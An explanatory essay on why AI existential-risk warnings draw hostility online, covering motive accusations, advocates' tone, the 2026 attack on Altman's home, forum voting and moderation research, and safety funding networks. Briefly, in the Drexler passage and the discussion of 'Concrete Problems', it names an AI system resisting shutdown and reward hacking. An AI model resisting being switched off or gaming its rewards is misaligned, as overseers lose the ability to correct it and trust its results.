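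The sides in the AI debate are also much less distinct. Most Israelis know which side they are on, but Bristow and colleagues found many people whose opinions on AI fit neither camp. A programmer might fear superintelligence and still oppose licensing laws. Such people could reduce the hostility, though each camp might also mistake them for opponents.

Fifteen dollars for a pint of blood is also a trivial sum next to a stake in Anthropic or a twenty-year career. People might overestimate the influence of small payments and still be right about large ones. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt casual guesses about an anonymous commenter's motives than to ignore a chief executive's shares.

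### When to ask about motives

As with the companies' warnings, a speaker's motives matter most when people have to take the speaker's word for something. Barnes and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople often can't judge a scientific claim directly, so they decide whom to trust before they decide what is true. An argument that anyone can check, such as ben_w's arithmetic about arrows, is correct or incorrect no matter who makes it.

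Evidence for a motive should also be independent of the opinion it is meant to explain, as Imnimo's evidence about Altman was in the BBC thread. Saying that a critic must be in denial because nobody could honestly doubt the danger, or that an advocate must be selling something because nobody could honestly believe in it, only restates the speaker's own confidence.

People who question others' motives should be ready to answer for their own. Safety researchers and open-source developers can have interests as real as a chief executive's shares. Some safety researchers depend on donors who worry about extinction, and a few have built a reputation on predicting it. Some open-source developers run businesses that a licensing law could close.

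Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one shouldn't attribute to malice what stupidity can explain, is sometimes recommended by programmers, but it doesn't help much here because it replaces one insult with another. If a safety advocate stops calling a critic corrupt and starts calling them ignorant, which is another entry on Yampolskiy's list, the critic will probably be just as annoyed. The maxim leaves out the possibility that the other person knows the same facts and weighs them differently.

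## The view that safety advocates provoke the reaction

Some critics think safety advocates would meet less hostility if they behaved differently. They complain that advocates predict doom too confidently, write at great length in their own jargon, treat critics as ignorant and listen mainly to their friends. After someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026, critics also blamed advocates' warnings for violence. Some of this criticism comes from SneerClub, a subreddit that exists to mock the rationalist community, and some from inside that community.

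### Too much certainty

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an unhedged conditional. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi argues that people who believe the claim should state it in exactly this conditional form, because it describes cause and effect without calling anybody a murderer. But a reader who expects companies to build superintelligence soon will take the title as a prediction that everyone will die, and one who sees no danger may take it as fanaticism.

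Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that in AI safety "possibilities have been mistaken for inevitabilities". He objects to the assumption that every sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Animals have a single viewpoint and descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce, a history AI systems don't share. Supporters of instrumental convergence can answer that a system doesn't need an evolved fear of death to resist being switched off. But they are still assuming a system that pursues its own goals over time, which is part of what Drexler doubts.

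*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that the concern is real but objects to the "desperate tone" of AI doomerism, which reminds its author of earlier alarms. The author's father believed that people who can't face their own mortality project the fear onto the world and turn plausible problems into existential ones. The author isn't sure this account of people's motives is right but thinks there is something to it.

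Defenders reply that most advocates are much less certain than the book's title suggests. One of them pointed out on SneerClub that even Yudkowsky allows that he could be wrong, and argued that the time to sound an alarm is while a disaster is only possible. Hubinger, for example, estimates the chance at above 10% within a decade. The complaint is unfair to people like Hubinger, but it is fair to the most confident advocates, who wrote the best-known book.

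### Long texts and private words

Yudkowsky responded to the violence of April 2026 with an essay of several thousand words. On Hacker News, guelo said they had read about half of it, enough to understand that Yudkowsky wanted international treaties like those of the Cold War. Another user, handoflixue, recommended one short paragraph as a summary of the rest.

LessWrong's vocabulary can be just as discouraging. Its users say "Moloch" for a situation where competition pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants. When a newcomer posted long essays arguing that competition would make extinction from AI inevitable, another user told him that the idea already had this name. The user explained that people get annoyed when newcomers don't learn the background first, although learning it is a lot of work. The user also defended the site's technical terms as more precise than ordinary words. The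 newcomer replied that the well-known essay on Moloch never reaches his conclusion. If he was right, the familiar word made it easier to miss what was new in his argument.

Programmers may resent being told to read a long series of essays before anyone will answer their objections, especially if they doubt that the subject is real. Unfamiliar jargon alone probably doesn't offend them, since they use plenty themselves and often tell beginners to read the manual.

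Much of the field's technical work doesn't require this reading. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning a philosophical worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking and how a system can explore safely. A machine-learning researcher can work on either of these without knowing what "Moloch" refers to.

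A reader commenting on Transformer thought the field had also failed to explain its work to non-experts. The reader wrote that researchers publish raw technical papers and appeal to billions of future lives but tell few human stories, whereas climate scientists at least made their research understandable. Better explanations might well help, but climate scientists met a great deal of hostility even after people understood them.

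### Treating critics as beginners

In a LessWrong discussion of whether the site might be completely wrong about AI, one user put the possibility that AI would have little impact by 2100 in the "settled-questions bin next to theism". Another user agreed that the question was easy but downvoted the comment for its tone. A third thought most intelligent critics hadn't considered the subject in depth and were attacking garbled versions of the argument. Someone else named Robin Hanson and the philosopher William MacAskill as counterexamples, since both know the argument well and are more optimistic.

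A critic in the same discussion thought LessWrong looked much like an imaginary forum obsessed with the dangers of time travel. The imaginary forum's posts are persuasive and full of references, and its users greet each new physics experiment with horror, but nobody discusses the obvious holes in the theory. He also doubted that AI could improve itself, partly because nature contains no example of it. One user answered that objection well by pointing out that nature contains no steam engines or transistors either.

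Another reply compared people to a gorilla that thinks it could punch any human intruder and can't imagine a tranquilliser dart. The analogy makes the same point as ben_w's chess example, but it also likens the critic to the gorilla, and it could be used to support nearly any claim about what a superintelligence could do.

SneerClub's users are no more welcoming. In the thread *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, someone who enjoyed the mockery but took AI risk seriously asked about the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. One user replied that the real risks were the arrest of dissidents, automated weapons and factory accidents, not a "magical superintelligence" that wipes out life within hours. When a user pointed out that some signatories were respected researchers who didn't work on AI safety, another answered that a physics professor can't make a perpetual motion machine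 plausible by talking about it. One user thought the LessWrong crowd were wrong but sincere. Another challenged that comment and reported that the moderators had banned them for disagreeing. A moderator eventually locked the thread because "sneerclub is not debate club".

One user in the thread complained that safety advocates showed no interest in the work of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who study the harm that existing AI systems do. The user compared advocates to people who find it boring to secure clean water for Flint, the Michigan city with the contaminated supply, but vital to secure it for Mars. Another user wanted people to work on present and future risks together. Advocates could do this without giving up any of their beliefs about extinction, but it probably wouldn't satisfy people who come to SneerClub to mock them.

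### A closed community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field as an "epistemic community", a network of people with shared ideas about what counts as knowledge and what should follow from it. They examined four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (careers advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), their main concerns are that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has great influence on policy for its size, and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. The notes to a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, use harsher language, describing a community propped up by a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

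Later work describes the AI safety community similarly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls it "dynamic, yet insular" and notes its overlapping funding networks. It also repeats an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's intellectual roots lie in a second wave of eugenics. That history may explain some people's distrust, but it doesn't make the field's arguments wrong. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and experts in AI ethics. Some thought the two groups' goals were aligned and that the real obstacle was access to people and knowledge. One felt that even shared conferences leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

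These studies are good evidence that the field is close-knit, but they don't show that its habits cause the hostility on technical forums. Most people who call a warning "marketing" have probably never heard of the field's prize competitions. The habits could still contribute indirectly, since people who mostly talk to those who share their assumptions get little practice defending them.

Hostility may also have helped cause the insularity. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought the subject's association with science fiction had put off some academics. People who worried about the risk therefore had reason to build their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by doing so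 they left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths.

### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that prosecutors filed federal charges against a 20-year-old suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, and that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts a second attack two days later, but OpenAI said that incident had no connection to Altman.

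In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Y Combinator president Garry Tan called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and described Moreno-Gama as a member of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. PauseAI denies that he was ever a member. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server, and that PauseAI says none contained an explicit call to violence. A separate group, Stop AI, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after getting a firm yes.

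The political scientist David Karpf notes in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals* that political violence prompts a rush to discredit whichever movement people associate with it, so it matters where they draw the movement's boundary. A headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi's Associated Press report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), used the label "AI doomer" for the suspect, which people also use for Hinton and Bengio.

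### "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence"

Three days after the attack, thedudeabides5 posted an essay with this title to Hacker News. The discussion had 71 comments after about an hour, according to a copy on frontpage. PaulHoule had been making the same argument for years, that anyone who really believed Yudkowsky would be taking direct action instead of posting on LessWrong. He said he wasn't advocating violence but thought the whole movement was performative, and he compared it to Scientology's pursuit of rich donors.

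Several users disagreed. virissimo asked whether people who fear accidents in dangerous virus research should quit their jobs and become terrorists. SpicyLemonZest pointed out that Yudkowsky had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders, who then proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres. jmull thought the attacker had only made himself look like an extremist and increased resistance to his views.

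Zvi describes the accusation as a trap. Critics say that advocates who support violence are dangerous and must be stopped, and that those who condemn it don't believe their own warnings and can be ignored. He collected examples from X, including a user who asked Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, why she didn't bomb a data centre.

Yudkowsky argues in his essay that violence wouldn't work, contrary to what the accusation assumes. A ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, so stopping one company or executive would leave others to carry on. Closing 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people. He also distinguishes between laws, which people can learn and obey, and private violence, which they can't predict.

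Some critics think Eliezer Yudkowsky supports violence, because he has said since 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. One can reasonably call this policy reckless, especially if the data centre belongs to a nuclear power. But it is a proposal for governments to enforce a treaty, and it gives no private person permission to attack anyone.

The argument that violence doesn't work depends on the facts of each case. A LessWrong commenter noted that "useless" is a stronger claim than "less useful than peaceful campaigning", and the evidence mainly supports the weaker claim. In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments, Orazani and colleagues found that reading about nonviolent protests made people more favourable to the protesters' cause, while reading about violent protests had no significant effect. Zvi avoids this difficulty by calling violence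 immoral even where it would be effective. MostlyStable took the same view on Hacker News, and it is consistent with believing that extinction is likely.

### Whether warnings encourage violence anyway

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even without any call for violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues at greater length that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Her examples include the Islamic State, far-right groups that want to bring down society, and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

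Abrams aims most of her criticism at the industry, quoting Altman and Musk. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* likewise asks who made the debate so heated before Altman asked the public to calm down. Activists might reasonably object to being blamed for a message that chief executives were also delivering.

Her own figures suggest that apocalyptic belief rarely leads to violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. Such beliefs may still push a few people already inclined to violence to act, but comparisons with other movements can't show whether the belief or the way it is worded is responsible. If the belief is responsible, describing the same danger more calmly wouldn't help much.

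Telling peaceful advocates to be quiet could also backfire. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI thinks nonviolent organising gives people an alternative to violence.

Zvi accepts that some advocates should change how they talk. He wants them to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, but he would have them keep speaking bluntly about extinction and estimating its probability. He also asks both sides to accept that their opponents usually mean what they say. At least one reader was still hostile. On the site that now hosts SneerClub's archive, gerikson (2026) replied that Zvi was evading the question of how to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and said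 he had "the moral gravitas of a dormouse".

### Crying wolf

Critch and Krueger worried in 2020 that if advocates raised too many alarms that later looked unreasonable, people would come to see any discussion of existential risk from AI as inflammatory. They called this the "cry wolf" effect. They didn't name any warnings that had already failed.

Critics have since suggested several, but some of those warnings were less dramatic than people remember.

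| Warning | What its authors claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on nanotechnology, about 1999 | It would probably arrive by 2010 and would be likely to destroy humanity | It didn't arrive |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the full release |
| The open letter of March 2023 | Laboratories should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | They didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed |

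Only the first of these was a failed prediction of extinction. Ben Garfinkel recalled it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, in an essay urging people not to defer too much to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the prediction and has since disowned his writing from that period. The prediction was about a different technology, but it is still fair to mention when someone asks others to trust his judgment. OpenAI never said that GPT-2 might kill everyone, and the people who signed the 2023 letter didn't predict that the next model would.

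One good outcome also does little to refute a warning about a possible disaster. Suppose advocates warn of five independent risks, each with a 10% chance of disaster. Even if every estimate is correct, the chance that nothing happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If nothing does, listeners will probably remember five false alarms. Advocates can avoid this problem by not giving dates or probabilities, but then critics accuse them of making claims nobody can test.

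Being too cautious when describing risks also has a downside. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, they would sound less worried in public than they really are, and people would have less reason to prepare.

### Whether milder words would help

Nobody seems to have tested whether gentler warnings about AI get a friendlier reception on technical forums. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines measured concern about risks, not hostility towards the people who warn of them, and Abrams doesn't test any wording.

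Research on alarming messages about other subjects has had mixed results. A large meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found that frightening messages generally change attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they also tell people what they can do. But Feinberg and Willer (2011) found that dire messages about global warming made people more sceptical of it if they strongly believed the world is just.

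A test of this view would have to distinguish wording that makes replies more hostile from wording that only attracts more replies. Suppose an alarming post draws 200 replies, 40 of them hostile, and a milder version draws 50, 10 of them hostile. The milder version draws 30 fewer hostile replies, but the hostile share is 20% in both cases, so the change in wording has only reduced the number of replies. To separate the two effects, researchers could write several versions of the same argument, varying the tone separately from the stated probability of disaster, and show them at random to members of technical forums. They would then need to record how many people finished reading, how many replied, and how many of those replies attacked the author.

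The few examples suggest that mild wording does little to prevent hostile reactions. The 2023 statement was a single sentence that didn't say how likely extinction was, and a SneerClub user still called it PR for people like Yudkowsky. At the start of 2026, Amodei asked for discussion of AI's risks to be "sober" and "fact-based", but when he proposed mandatory testing that June, commenters on Hacker News accused him of marketing.

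## How forums turn disagreement into hostility

If a forum produces hostility whatever the subject, even a mildly worded warning will draw hostile replies. On this view, threads about AI safety turn nasty for the same reasons as threads about immigration or programming languages. This can happen without anyone becoming more hostile, because the people with the strongest feelings write most of the posts, other members vote on them, software arranges them using those votes, and readers mistake what they see for the opinion of the whole forum.

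### From a mild opinion to a hostile page

In an invented example, 10,000 members of a forum see a warning about AI, and each has an opinion of it between −10 (its author is a fraud) and +10 (its author is completely right). If 9,500 are slightly doubtful, at −1, and the other 500, or 5%, are contemptuous, at −9, the average is a mild −1.4.

People rarely bother to post a mild opinion. Suppose 2% of the doubtful members and 20% of the contemptuous ones post one comment each. Most readers look only at the top 30 comments. If voters prefer put-downs to mild doubt, those 30 might include 20 contemptuous comments and 10 doubtful ones. Finally, suppose a reader judging the forum's mood gives each contemptuous comment twice the weight of a doubtful one.

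| Stage | Contemptuous | Doubtful | Contemptuous share | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | −1.4 |
| People who comment | 100 | 190 | 34% | −3.8 |
| Top 30 comments | 20 | 10 | 67% | −6.3 |
| Reader's impression | 20, counted twice | 10 | 80% | −7.4 |

In this example, the contemptuous 5% write two-thirds of what people read, even though nobody has changed their mind or paid for replies. Each step relies on an assumption, and some of these assumptions have much better support than others.

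### Who writes the comments

The best evidence about who takes part in online hostility comes from research on politics. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) investigated why political discussions seem nastier online than face to face, using six surveys and two experiments with a total of 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. They found little support for the popular theory that people behave worse when they can't see each other. People who said they were hostile online said they were just as hostile in person, and they tended to crave status.

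Calmer people may also stay away. In *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, Khan summarizes research in which people who weren't hostile tended to avoid online political discussions, even civil ones, in two of three samples. The internet also gives rude people a larger audience, since an insult on Hacker News can reach thousands of people rather than the few at a dinner table. *The internet does not turn people into trolls* (Ulvgraven, 2021) reports that few participants felt personally attacked online or offline, but that they often saw other people attacked online.

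These findings rely on self-reports, and people who are ruder online may not notice it. Personality also can't be the whole explanation, because Bor, Marie and colleagues surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found more hostility in less equal and less democratic societies (*Social media users experience more political hostility*, 2026).

Ordinary people can also behave badly when something provokes them. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) paid 667 people in the United States to take a quiz and then comment on a news article. Some took an easy quiz and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. Others took a very hard quiz, averaged 1.9, and were told that the usual score was eight. Their answers to a questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had put them in a worse mood.

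The article argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton instead of Bernie Sanders. Some participants saw three civil comments below it, while others saw three insulting ones, including one that called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". Two experts then judged the 791 comments that participants wrote, without knowing which version each participant had seen. Trolling made up 35% of the comments from participants who had taken an easy quiz and seen civil comments, and 68% from those who had taken a hard quiz and seen insulting ones. With only the hard quiz or only the insults, the rate was just under 50%. The experts counted irrelevant remarks as trolling, which may be why the rate was high even after an easy quiz and civil comments.

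Participants had to leave at least one comment, though many of them would have said nothing on a real forum. The experiment therefore shows how the setting affects what people write, but not who chooses to comment.

Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website, where users could flag abuse. They compared users who had just received their first flag with unflagged users from the same discussion. Readers flagged 4.6% of the first group's next comments in a different discussion, and 2.1% of the second group's. Taking part in a discussion where someone else was flagged seemed to have a smaller effect (2.2% compared with 1.7%). Users with no earlier flags wrote 26% of all flagged comments. Some of them may still have been habitual trolls, because the 26% includes each troll's first flagged comment and the data covered only nine months.

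The two lines of research disagree less than their titles suggest. Bor and Petersen compared online discussions with face-to-face ones, while Cheng and colleagues compared online discussions with each other. A few habitually hostile people could start the hostility, and members in a bad mood could then join in. For example, a programmer who has spent the day fixing bad machine-written code and has just read three comments calling a safety researcher a fraud is unlikely to write a generous comment.

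### What people vote for

There is some evidence that criticism does well on Hacker News, but much less evidence that insults do. In Dubach's study of about 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments, negative posts averaged 35.6 points, 27% more than the average of 28 for all posts. The gap between negative posts and the rest is larger than 27%, because the average for all posts includes the negative ones. If 65% of posts were negative, the others must have averaged about 14 points.

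Even so, the study can't show that a negative tone leads to more upvotes. A security breach or a sudden price rise is bad news that matters to programmers, so they might upvote a report of it however calmly it was written. Dubach acknowledges this and suspects that tone and the importance of the news each partly explain the votes. Researchers could separate the two effects by posting similar stories with randomly chosen positive or negative headlines and comparing the votes.

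A few very popular posts can also raise an average considerably. If 99 posts average 28 points and one more gets 788, the average for all 100 is 35.6. Votes on Hacker News are uneven. When Dubach tracked the site for 27 days in December 2025, the bottom 80% of posts received less than 10% of the upvotes.

Negative comments are also not necessarily hostile. Dubach's examples include scepticism about announcements and frustration with programming interfaces, and he thinks most of the negativity is substantive criticism. Comments on the news seem at least as negative. *Breaking the News* (2015) classified 75% of comments on online news as negative, and the figure was about the same under neutral headlines.

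A small number of early votes can influence which threads people see. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) gives the formula that Reddit used at the time to rank posts within a subreddit:

score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − age ÷ 750

Here the logarithm is to base 10 and age is in minutes. Going from 1 net vote to 10 raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100, and either increase offsets 12.5 hours of age. Dubach found that how quickly a Hacker News post gained points in its first two hours correlated strongly (0.82) with its final score. But posts with high scores didn't gain votes faster than posts with low ones, so early votes may simply reflect what members like.

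Voters seem to prefer civil comments to insults. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants upvoted the insulting opening comments 36% of the time and the civil ones 90%, but the insults still made later comments worse. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. Where they could count likes or upvotes, they found that among comments rude enough to count as toxic, the more toxic ones didn't get more.

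This makes the third row of the invented example doubtful. If comments reached the top 30 in proportion to the upvote rates in the experiment, about 5 of the 30 (17%) would be contemptuous, instead of 20. Votes might raise civil dismissals such as "it's just marketing" more than contemptuous comments, since a sceptical reader can agree with a civil dismissal in a second. Outsiders can't check this on Hacker News, because the site doesn't publish comment scores.

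### How readers judge the crowd

Readers have to guess from text how angry other people are, and they tend to guess too high. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) used software to find people who had just tweeted about a contentious subject in American politics, and asked them within 15 minutes how outraged they had felt while writing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Other social media users then read the tweets and guessed. In three studies, with 110, 190 and 350 readers, the guesses were about 0.6 points too high. Readers didn't overestimate happiness in the same way.

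The more readers used social media to learn about politics, the more they tended to overestimate how outraged tweet authors were, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). The studies can't establish whether readers misread the tweets or the authors made themselves sound angrier than they were.

Brady and colleagues then showed 600 people a simulated feed and asked how outraged the whole network was. One feed contained tweets whose writers had seemed much angrier to readers than they said they were. The other contained tweets that readers had judged more accurately. The writers reported about the same level of outrage in both feeds, but participants rated the first network at 5.82 and the second at 3.53. Much of this difference follows from how the researchers chose the tweets.

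The more informative comparison is within the first feed. Readers who had judged its tweets one at a time gave them an average of 5.30, so the crowd seemed angrier than its members did individually. The researchers concluded that people give the angriest messages extra weight. The last row of the invented example is based on the same assumption, and the shifts are roughly similar in size, about 9% of the scale in the experiment and 5% in the example.

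Such impressions may influence what people write. Another experiment had 1,200 participants, and those who saw the angrier-looking feed thought it more acceptable to post outraged tweets to that network. Brady told Popular Science, in *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, that moderate users might adopt a more extreme tone or stop taking part, and that either would make the average conversation more extreme. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found an error that had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but he got the same effects after correcting it.

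### Why every side thinks the site is against it

Hacker News members on opposite sides of a dispute often tell its moderators that the site is biased against them. One moderator, dang, calls this possibly the most consistent phenomenon they have seen. He thinks members are more likely to notice comments they dislike and react more strongly to them. After reading the same threads, someone who likes AI remembers the attacks on it and someone who dislikes AI remembers the praise, so they complain of opposite biases.

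In a 1985 study of what psychologists call the hostile media effect, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the coverage favoured the other side.

dang thinks Hacker News has a worse case of this than other large sites. People on X choose whom to follow and people on Reddit choose their subreddits, but Hacker News puts everybody in the same threads, where they are more likely to meet opponents. He also describes a user who linked to a vile reply as proof of how mean Hacker News was. The reply was from Twitter.

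His argument fits the 2025 thread in which midzer and ronsor had opposite impressions of how members vote on comments about AI. But complaints from both sides don't show that a forum is balanced. If 90% of the comments on a safety warning attacked its author, the other 10% could still annoy the author's critics. Only counting the comments could show which impression was closer to the truth.

### How Hacker News handles heated threads

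Hacker News tries to stop hostile comments from dominating a discussion. According to the moderator dang, users quickly flag most vile comments and moderators eventually flag most of the rest. Moderators also ban people. When a user asked for faster removals and bans, dang replied that the moderators were already trying to do this on every topic and would gladly use a more effective method if they knew one. The software also demotes overheated discussions, so fewer people see them.

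Removing a few comments can greatly change the average opinion on a page. In the invented example, if moderators removed 18 of the 20 contemptuous comments from the top 30 and doubtful ones took their places, the average would go from −6.3 to −1.5, almost exactly the average of the whole membership. Early removals probably help most, since Cheng and colleagues found that the opening comments affected later ones.

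Making people wait might help too. On CNN's website, users who had just been flagged were most likely to be flagged again if they posted within five minutes, and the risk fell gradually after that. Those who waited longer may have calmed down, or they may have had more self-control to begin with. Bor is less hopeful about teaching people better manners. He told Ulvgraven that hostile people know their words hurt, so forums need clear rules, moderators to enforce them and ways to reduce the reach of hateful people.

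These methods work better against insults than against civil accusations. A moderator who removed a polite claim that a safety researcher is only trying to sell something could easily seem to be protecting the industry. Lowering the rank of a whole thread hides the careful replies as well as the rude ones, and it doesn't calm the people already arguing. Someone who sees a discussion of AI risk disappear from the front page might also suspect the site of taking sides.

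### Arguments before there were feeds

If votes and ranking software were the main cause of hostility, older forums without them should have been calmer. Avalle and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison because they go back to 1989 and include Usenet, an early network of discussion groups with no votes or recommended posts. The researchers used Google's Perspective tool to label comments as toxic, and the table shows some of their results.

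| Discussions | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet, news | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| Usenet, politics | 1992–2005 | 8% |
| Reddit, news | 2018 | 9% |
| Reddit, science | 2018–2022 | 1% |
| Twitter, news | 2020–2022 | 7% |
| Voat, politics | 2014–2020 | 19% |

People on Usenet were about as rude as people on Twitter, so nasty arguments don't require a ranked feed. The comparison is imperfect, since the platforms had different users and rules, and a modern tool may misclassify old slang. Voat was unmoderated, so its high rate suggests that moderation matters. The two Reddit rows differ even though the science and news discussions used the same voting system, which suggests that subject or local moderation also matters.

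Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads were more toxic on nearly every platform they studied. Within long threads, the toxic share stayed about the same from beginning to end, which suggests that the pattern isn't caused by people getting angrier as they argue. They think controversy is a better explanation. Where they could estimate users' politics, threads with a wider range of political views tended to be both longer and more toxic. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI that attracts both believers and scoffers should produce a long thread that is fairly unpleasant from the start.

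Toxicity was also highest when people were commenting fastest. This is compatible with the steady monthly toxicity rates that Zhang and colleagues found on Reddit, because a burst of comments in one thread is different from a busy month across many forums.

Fewer people also took part as threads went on, while those who stayed commented more, in both toxic and non-toxic threads. A reader who arrives late may therefore be watching a few persistent people argue. Only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 users were extremely toxic, but most active users had written at least one toxic comment. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary people sometimes join in.

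### What the setting cannot explain

Hacker News user johnfn told the site's moderator, dang, that arguments about AI differed in kind from earlier ones. johnfn had once zealously supported the programming language TypeScript and found its critics infuriating, but they had never attacked johnfn's engineering ability or called johnfn's software embarrassing, as critics of AI now did. dang answered that more people feel more intensely about AI than about TypeScript. That could explain why the arguments are angrier, but not why the insults are about competence. johnfn was also defending AI tools, not warning about extinction, and safety advocates face different accusations.

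Some hostile reactions stem from the subject of AI safety rather than from how forums count votes or rank comments. The accusation that safety researchers seek regulatory capture makes sense only because AI companies sell the technology they warn about and lobby over the rules for it. Comparisons with a religion also depend on what the warnings are about. Writers have criticised the warnings as hype or marketing in Prospect and Jacobin too, which are edited magazines and don't rank arguments by votes.

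A forum may help an accusation spread. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study responded to the tone of the opening comments, and people might pick up a theory about motives in the same way. If the top commenter calls a warning marketing, the next twenty people may argue about marketing instead of the danger. This could make one explanation seem much more popular than it is, but the first commenter still had to find it plausible.

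The same process can make either side look hostile. On a forum where people who fear AI have the strongest feelings, they would write most of the harsh comments, and their critics would complain about the tone. Comparing AI safety threads with threads on other harshly discussed topics, as suggested earlier, would help show how much hostility the subject itself adds, if researchers matched the threads for length and range of opinion. If the safety threads were still more hostile, the forum setting could not fully explain the hostility.

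## Whether funded campaigns drive the hostility

Safety advocates and their critics each suspect the other side of paying for its online support. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately accused some advocates of serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The advocates called this intimidation, and some have since accused the AI industry of paying for attacks on them.

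Paying for a post, promoting a post and funding a person are different activities, though accusations often treat them as the same. If a campaign pays someone to write a post, readers have good reason to doubt that the writer means it. Promoting an existing post can make a sincere opinion look more popular than it is. Paying the salary of someone who already holds an opinion gives that person more time to express it, but doesn't create the opinion.

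### Who pays for AI safety

Sacks complained of "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) traces largely to effective altruism. The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gave $55 million in 2019 to set up CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

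It has also supported the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in the US Congress and government agencies, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work at news organisations. So critics are right that one network of donors supports researchers, policy staff and journalists. These grants mostly fund people, and they don't show whether the recipients changed their opinions to get them.

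Sam Bankman-Fried made AI safety's association with effective altruism embarrassing. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give his fortune away. By the end of June 2022, his Future Fund had committed more than $130 million to AI safety and other causes, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic that year. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers. Although his fraud justifies distrust of donors' professed ideals, it is a poor reason to reject the research of people who took his money without knowing where it came from.

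The donors' investments are a more relevant conflict of interest. Dossier points out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to safety groups, led the company's first major funding round. Such a donor could profit from rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors, but he could also lose a great deal if governments adopted the pause that some safety groups want.

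"Effective altruist" has become an accusation in itself. In September 2026, a Pentagon account posted that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. The label covers people who disagree about policy, since only some of the movement's organisations want heavy regulation or a pause. It also fits Hinton badly, because he worked on neural networks for decades before the movement existed.

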